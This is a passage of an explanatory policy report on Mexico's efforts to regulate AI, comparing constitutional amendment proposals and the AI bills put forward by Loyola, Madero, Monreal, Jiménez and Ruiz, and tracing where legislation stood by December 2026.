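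Eruviel Ávila, a Green Party deputy who chairs the chamber's science committee, made the most far-reaching proposal. It would amend nine articles, according to its *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025). It would oblige the state to guarantee access to AI, as it already must for the internet, and would allow the police to use AI if they respect human rights. It would also add a definition of AI to the Constitution, close to the OECD's. That seems unwise because the technology changes so quickly, and correcting the definition would take another two-thirds vote and the approval of 17 local legislatures. Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) lists 17 signatories from five parties, including ten Greens and only four from Morena.

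The PAN deputies Martha Moya and Federico Döring returned to the simple addition in November 2025. Their bill would set a deadline for Congress to review existing law and, only if necessary, pass new laws, according to the bill's *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025). That would leave Congress free to choose a federal law, a general law or a set of smaller changes.

Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's deputies, had signed Ávila's proposal before presenting her own to the Permanent Commission, which sits while Congress is in recess. Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) quotes her wording, which covers the "use and implementation" of AI systems. Ávila's also covers development. Read strictly, Jiménez's version might not let Congress regulate how a company trains a model, though Congress could still use its power over copyright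 for that. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reported that she would ask state legislatures for their views on a general law after the amendment passed, when they would already have voted on giving Congress the power.

### Why Monreal turned to an amendment

Monreal doesn't mention his 2024 bill in his 2025 reasons for the amendment, but by that reasoning the bill was open to challenge, because Article 73 didn't name AI in 2024 either. His doubts about Congress's power seem to date from around August 2024, about five months after the bill appeared and while he was still a senator. In his footnotes, he cites a manual of commercial law that he or his staff consulted on 5 August and an article on the principle of legality consulted on 7 August.

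Monreal's aim had also grown from a federal law in 2024 to a general law in 2025. He writes that no express provision lets Congress issue rules on AI, which would rule out both. He doesn't argue that Congress had the power to pass the first but not the second, though someone could consistently hold that view.

The shift from an ordinary law to a constitutional amendment became politically possible after the June 2024 election. Earlier that year, Morena and its allies didn't have two-thirds of either chamber, so they could pass only ordinary laws on their own. The election gave them enough deputies for an amendment, and by February 2025 they had already passed several. The shift is good evidence that Monreal had come to see the lack of an express power as a legal risk. But no account reports that a committee raised this risk about the 2024 bill, so the shift doesn't show that the risk stopped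 it.

### The promises of 2026

Inside Global Tech had expected the amendment to move quickly, because the leader of Morena's deputies had introduced it and it fitted President Sheinbaum's digital strategy. Seventeen months later, Monreal was still calling for action. In *Regulación*, a column of 13 July 2026, he argued that rules guide more than they restrain, and that innovation does better with legal certainty (Monreal Ávila, 2026). He also backed Sheinbaum's call for a debate with Congress, universities and specialists.

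On 21 July Monreal promised to make AI a priority of the session beginning in September, according to *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa* (Vázquez, 2026). *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (El Imparcial, 2026) lists it as one of five priority projects. A week later he told reporters that Mexico was late and that none of the AI initiatives, including one of his own, had made progress. He spoke as if he had no part in the delay, although he helped to set the chamber's agenda. *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (Díaz, 2026) links his remarks to a controversy over admissions at Mexico's national university.

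In September the amendment seemed to become an explicit condition for a law. La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported on 14 September that a party group would support Sheinbaum's call to advance on AI "once the constitutional reform is approved". This probably means the change to Article 73, but the report is about AI in politics, so it could mean an electoral reform proposed that year, which also dealt with AI. The Senate's AI commission planned a similar order. Vocero reported that its work plan included studying the constitutional route to a general law.

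On 22 September, ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026) still described Congress as moving towards a general law by the end of the year. That left little time to pass an amendment, have 17 state legislatures approve it and then pass the law, although the judicial reform shows that the first two steps can take only days.

No account mentions a committee report or a floor vote on any of the eight proposals, and commentary from the end of the year treats legislation as still to come. On 18 November, López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, was asking what kind of AI law the country needed. On 7 December, eight days before the ordinary session was due to end, López Martínez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, described Mexico as facing its "legislative moment". The coalition had 30 votes to spare in the Chamber of Deputies, and the idea had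 support in every major party, so the coalition's failure to act seems to reflect its priorities more than a lack of votes.

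## How do Mexico's other AI bills compare, and where does legislation stand?

Mexico still had no comprehensive AI law in early December 2026. Morena legislators have proposed several since 2024. Like the Monreal bill, their main proposals would set stricter rules for riskier systems, but they leave out the telecommunications regulator, the general permit and the income-based fines. Congress has passed narrower rules on particular uses of AI, and state legislatures have approved dozens of proposals. President Sheinbaum said on 3 December that regulation was indispensable, but her planned forums on it will not begin until 2027.

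### Two lighter bills from 2023

On 23 May 2023, PAN deputy Loyola Vera proposed the *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, a bill to regulate AI through an ethics council. The council would have had 14 members from research, business, civil society and public bodies. It would have advised on official standards, the kind of technical rules Mexico already uses for food labels. Every public or private body would have had to tell the council how it used AI. The bill has no risk classes, permits or fines. The council would have referred breaches to a science council for punishment, but the bill doesn't specify what the punishment would be.

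Loyola credits his definition of AI to the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, which is probably also the source of Monreal's wording, so the resemblance doesn't show that Monreal copied from him. Loyola also argued that Congress could already legislate on AI because AI is an information technology, a view Monreal rejected in 2025.

Madero Muñoz proposed banning five uses of AI in November 2023. Four resemble uses banned in the European draft of the time: harmful subliminal techniques, exploiting people's age or disability, discriminatory systems, and live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for crime and national security. The fifth is altering images, sound or data and presenting them as true. That ban would have covered the fake video of a candidate that Monreal's labelling rule missed.

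Enforcement would have been weak. The National Copyright Institute would have acted only when an interested party complained, and would have had just five working days to decide once it had the evidence. The highest fine was 2,000 UMA (a unit Mexico uses to keep fines in line with inflation), or about 235,000 pesos in 2026. The Spanish recruitment company in the earlier example would have risked just over 0.1% of its income.

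### Jiménez's law on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI

Gabriela Jiménez and 31 other deputies from Morena and its ally, the Green Party, signed a far more ambitious bill in April 2025. The text, in Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Anexo II-1-2* (2025), has 29 chapters on subjects ranging from children's education to data centres' electricity use. Monreal led Morena's deputies at the time, but he did not sign the bill.

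The bill sorts AI systems into four "traffic light" classes: minimal, limited, high and prohibited. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, need no authorisation, so the maker of a chess app could launch it without approval. This would fix the Monreal bill's most serious weakness. The bill also gives examples of high-risk uses, including health, justice, education and hiring, so the Spanish company would know in advance that its tool was high-risk.

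The company would first have to assess the tool's likely effects on people. A new National Algorithmic Audit Platform would then have to evaluate the tool and validate its technical suitability before the company could enter it in a public register. The bill calls this registration, but it would work much like a permit. Launching without it would be an offence, and the authorities could later revoke the tool's "authorisation" to operate.

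A job applicant whom the tool ranked last could ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision, and the operator would have 15 working days to respond. No account of the Monreal bill mentions these rights. For someone who can't prove in court that an algorithm caused the harm, they may be more useful than a permit.

The bill is less clear about who would be in charge. Article 7 names four ministries, then lists the anti-corruption and science ministries, the human rights commission, the consumer protection agency, state governments and the audit platform. The register would belong to "the competent authority", but the article that creates the register doesn't identify that authority. A National AI Council would advise them all, but its members would be unpaid, its opinions would be non-binding, and it would have to meet only twice a year.

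Some of the bill's provisions are also much too broad. Article 88 prohibits "black boxes", systems whose workings or decisions nobody can explain. Developers can't fully explain how large language models reach their answers, so a strict reading would ban most chatbots, including ones that other articles treat as limited-risk. Article 3 applies the law to any system that affects Mexicans, apparently even abroad. A Houston landlord who used software to screen a Mexican tenant might have to comply.

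Jiménez called the bill a federal law, but it gives duties to state and municipal authorities, as a general law would. This raises the constitutional doubt that she later proposed to remove with an amendment.

### Ruiz's national law

Karina Ruiz Ruiz, a Morena senator, proposed a National AI Law in February 2026. It is much shorter than Jiménez's bill and would put a single new agency, under the science ministry, in charge. The agency would classify systems by risk, but the bill names no classes and gives few criteria. That would let the agency respond to new technology without waiting for Congress, but companies would not know their obligations until it published its rules.

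Ruiz pays particular attention to discrimination and digital violence. Her bill bans making sexual images of people without their consent, and manipulating images, audio or video to extort or harass someone. It also recognises neurorights.

The provisions on penalties look unfinished. Article 42 makes it an offence to use a high-risk system without authorisation, but no article explains who grants authorisation or how to apply. It also penalises the use of systems that lack the certification or registration "required by this law", but the bill doesn't set out those requirements. Fines would be proportional to the damage, risk or benefit, with no minimum or maximum. A company could reasonably argue in court that it could not have known what the law required or what a breach would cost.

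The definition of AI is also still too broad. Article 12 covers any system that can perform tasks requiring human intelligence, including manipulating images or text, so it might cover photo-editing software.

| Bill | Risk classes | Authority | Authorisation before use | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyola Vera (PAN), May 2023 | None | Ethics council | None | None of its own |
| Madero Muñoz (independent group), November 2023 | None; five prohibited uses | National Copyright Institute | None | Warning; fine of 100 to 2,000 UMA |
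| Monreal (Morena), early 2024 | Unacceptable, high, low or minimal | IFT, with an advisory National AI Commission | Yes, probably for every system | Warning; fine of up to 10% of annual income; suspension |
| Jiménez (Morena), April 2025 | Prohibited, high, limited, minimal | Several ministries and agencies, with a National AI Council and an audit platform | Assessment, audit and registration for high-risk systems | Fine from 50 UMA, with no upper limit for very serious offences; suspension; ban on public contracts |
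| Ruiz Ruiz (Morena), February 2026 | Left to the agency | New agency under the science ministry | Implied for high-risk systems, but with no procedure | Fine of no set amount; suspension; withdrawal from the market |

### What survived from the Monreal bill

Risk-based regulation reappeared in later bills, but probably not because of Monreal. Jiménez's statement of reasons, as printed in Gaceta Parlamentaria, credits UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Commission, and doesn't mention his bill. Her four risk classes match the EU's, including the limited-risk class that Monreal's bill lacked. Ruiz doesn't mention Monreal's bill either. The bills resemble one another mainly because they draw on similar foreign models.

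Jiménez's bill also includes a weaker form of Monreal's rule that developers need consent for training data. It would require a copyright holder's express consent when "inappropriate use" affects the holder's rights, and it refers to licences and legal exceptions. Unlike Monreal's rule, this one covers all AI models, including image generators. The bill omits Monreal's procedure for settling such disputes through the regulator.

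Monreal's National AI Commission closely resembles Jiménez's National AI Council, although the council would include business and civil society as well as experts. Such advisory bodies are common, and Loyola proposed one before Monreal did.

Neither Jiménez nor Ruiz kept the 10% fine. Under Jiménez's bill, the fine for a serious offence would be at most 100,000 UMA, about 11.7 million pesos, which is heavy for the Spanish company but trivial for Google. Fines for very serious offences would be higher and have no ceiling, and the courts might object because the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Monreal's approach was better on this point because a percentage of income adjusts to the size of the company and still has a limit.

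The change of regulator matters more. By April 2025 the IFT was no longer an option, but Jiménez and Ruiz didn't turn to another independent regulator. Both their bills would rely mainly on the federal executive, which itself uses AI. Under Jiménez's bill, for example, the health ministry would help enforce the rules on AI in medicine while running hospitals that might use it. The human rights commission would provide some outside scrutiny, but its recommendations are not binding.

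### The Senate commission's draft

The Senate's special commission on AI, chaired by Rolando Zapata of the opposition PRI, produced its own draft in the spring of 2026. Press accounts differ on whether anyone formally introduced it. A commission can't propose laws itself, so the draft would have no legal standing until one or more senators signed and submitted it.

Later events suggest that the text was still open to changes in the autumn. Hoy Tamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) reported on 21 October that legislators and specialists were calling for regulation suited to Mexico's circumstances. Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026) reported that on 24 November an organisation called AMDC gave the Senate 58 proposals for the AI law and eight positions on freedom of expression. Groups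 usually send that many proposals while a text can still be changed.

This evidence is only suggestive, because senators can also take comments on a bill they have already introduced. As with Monreal's bill, "presented" can mean either a press event or a formal submission. Without an entry in the Senate's gazette, the draft is best treated as a proposal for discussion.

### Sector rules and state laws

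Congress has had more success with narrow problems. The rules that El Economista described cover the cloning of performers' voices and images and the use of algorithms at work. Since June 2025, the best-known labour rules have required ride-hailing and delivery platforms to tell their workers how algorithms affect the work they are offered. Those rules don't help applicants for ordinary office jobs who are rejected by a recruitment tool.

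Rules like these are easier to pass than a comprehensive law because they need no new regulator or agreed definition of AI, and they have obvious supporters, such as actors or couriers. But people without an organised lobby, including most job applicants, have to wait for protection.

State legislatures have been more active. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) reported in August that there were about 200 state initiatives on AI and that local legislatures had approved 39. Only two states had defined what AI is, so the 31 definitions that Flores Alcántara feared have not appeared yet. The more immediate problem is that, without a definition, judges could be left to decide what a law on AI covers. That would matter a great deal for a law that required companies to register their AI systems, though it may not matter much for a law against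 fake sexual images, which can describe the image rather than the technology.

State laws can also be short-lived. In San Luis Potosí, the local deputy Héctor Serrano promoted an AI reform known as the "Ley Serrano", which failed, apparently after the state's executive moved to repeal it. Pulso's *"El tiempo nos dará la razón", dice Serrano tras fallida ley* (2026) reported in July that Serrano complained of a media onslaught and still considered the reform a forerunner of the national debate.

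According to El Imparcial, fraud using synthetic identities and companies that keep no inventory of the technology they use are making a common framework more urgent. Missing inventories would also make any comprehensive law harder to apply, because a company can't classify or register systems it doesn't know it has.

### Investment and the missing strategy

Industry mainly warns that strict rules could drive investment away. Lawyers at Basham made a similar point in 2024 about the permits and fines in Monreal's bill. The warning is plausible, but how serious the risk is depends on the bill. A permit for every system would delay even harmless products, and a ban on black boxes could keep foreign chatbots out of Mexico. Jiménez's bill would also favour Mexican technology in public contracts, which foreign companies would dislike. A duty to tell people they are dealing with AI would cost very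 little by comparison.

Legislators reply that regulation can encourage innovation, and Ruiz Ruiz writes that good regulation helps "positive innovation" thrive. She cites an Amazon Web Services study in which 495,000 Mexican companies began using AI in a single year and 83% of the companies using it reported higher revenue. These figures are probably overstated, because Amazon sells AI services and the companies were describing their own results. They also show AI spreading quickly without a comprehensive law, which doesn't support her argument that Mexico needs one to keep up.

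Jiménez more practically proposes test environments in which a company could try out a new system under supervision for up to a year, with one possible extension. Her bill also bars anyone from applying the law as an unjustified barrier to legitimate experiments, research or ethical business. A company could cite that clause in court, but it would still have to meet the bill's many specific duties.

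Specialists have a different complaint, that Mexico is writing a law without a national AI strategy. Navarrete Lezama (2026) put this complaint in the headline of a September article, *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*. A strategy would set out what the government wants from AI, who is responsible and how much it will spend. Without one, legislators have to guess which ministry should be in charge, and their answer differs from bill to bill.

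Mexico once had the beginnings of an AI strategy. According to Loyola Vera, a March 2018 report made recommendations in five areas, including data, skills and ethics, and an official at the time called Mexico one of the first ten countries with a clear plan for AI. A new government took office that December, and its digital plans, published in 2021, stressed internet access and free software and did not explicitly mention AI.

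Ruiz and Jiménez both respond to the complaint by requiring a strategy by law. Ruiz would give the president 180 days to publish one. Her new agency would also have 180 days to open, so it might start too late to contribute. Jiménez would have the government write a strategy with the National AI Council, but the article requiring it sets no deadline.

The critics are right that a strategy should come before decisions about regulators and budgets, but the need for a strategy is a weaker reason to postpone everything else. For example, an applicant's right to have a person review an automated rejection doesn't depend on how much Mexico plans to spend on data centres. The government also doesn't need a law from Congress to publish a strategy.

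### From a law in 2026 to forums in 2027

On 22 September, ABC Color expected a general law by the end of 2026. Sheinbaum was more cautious on 24 September, when she called for a debate among experts and citizens and opposed banning AI (Uribe, 2026, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*). The deadline seems to have reflected hopes in Congress more than a commitment from her.

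Sheinbaum returned to the subject on 3 December. She said that Mexico needs rules to deal with AI's challenges and risks (Gutierrez, 2026, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*) and that it could not be left behind on regulation (Castillo Vázquez, 2026, *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*). But she announced only a series of forums, where specialists, legislators and representatives of various sectors will discuss rules for developing and using AI (El Imparcial, 2026, *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027*).

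Press coverage differed on whether this was progress. Zócalo's *Es indispensable regular la IA* (2026) led with Sheinbaum's support for regulation, while its *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) described a postponement. The second account is more accurate. No report gives an earlier date for the forums, but Sheinbaum had been calling for a debate since at least July, and Congress had expected to pass a law by now.

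The forums may also cover topics that the existing bills barely address. Sheinbaum spoke of regulating "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human abilities, and acknowledged that people disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI. Madero and Ruiz both mention the fear of losing control in their statements of reasons, but the articles of their bills deal with more familiar harms, such as discrimination, fake images and the misuse of personal data.

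Congress's spring session in 2027 runs from 1 February to 30 April, and Mexicans elect a new Chamber of Deputies on 6 June. If the forums take up the early months of the year, legislators will have to write and pass a law during an election campaign, as they would have had to with Monreal's bill in 2024.
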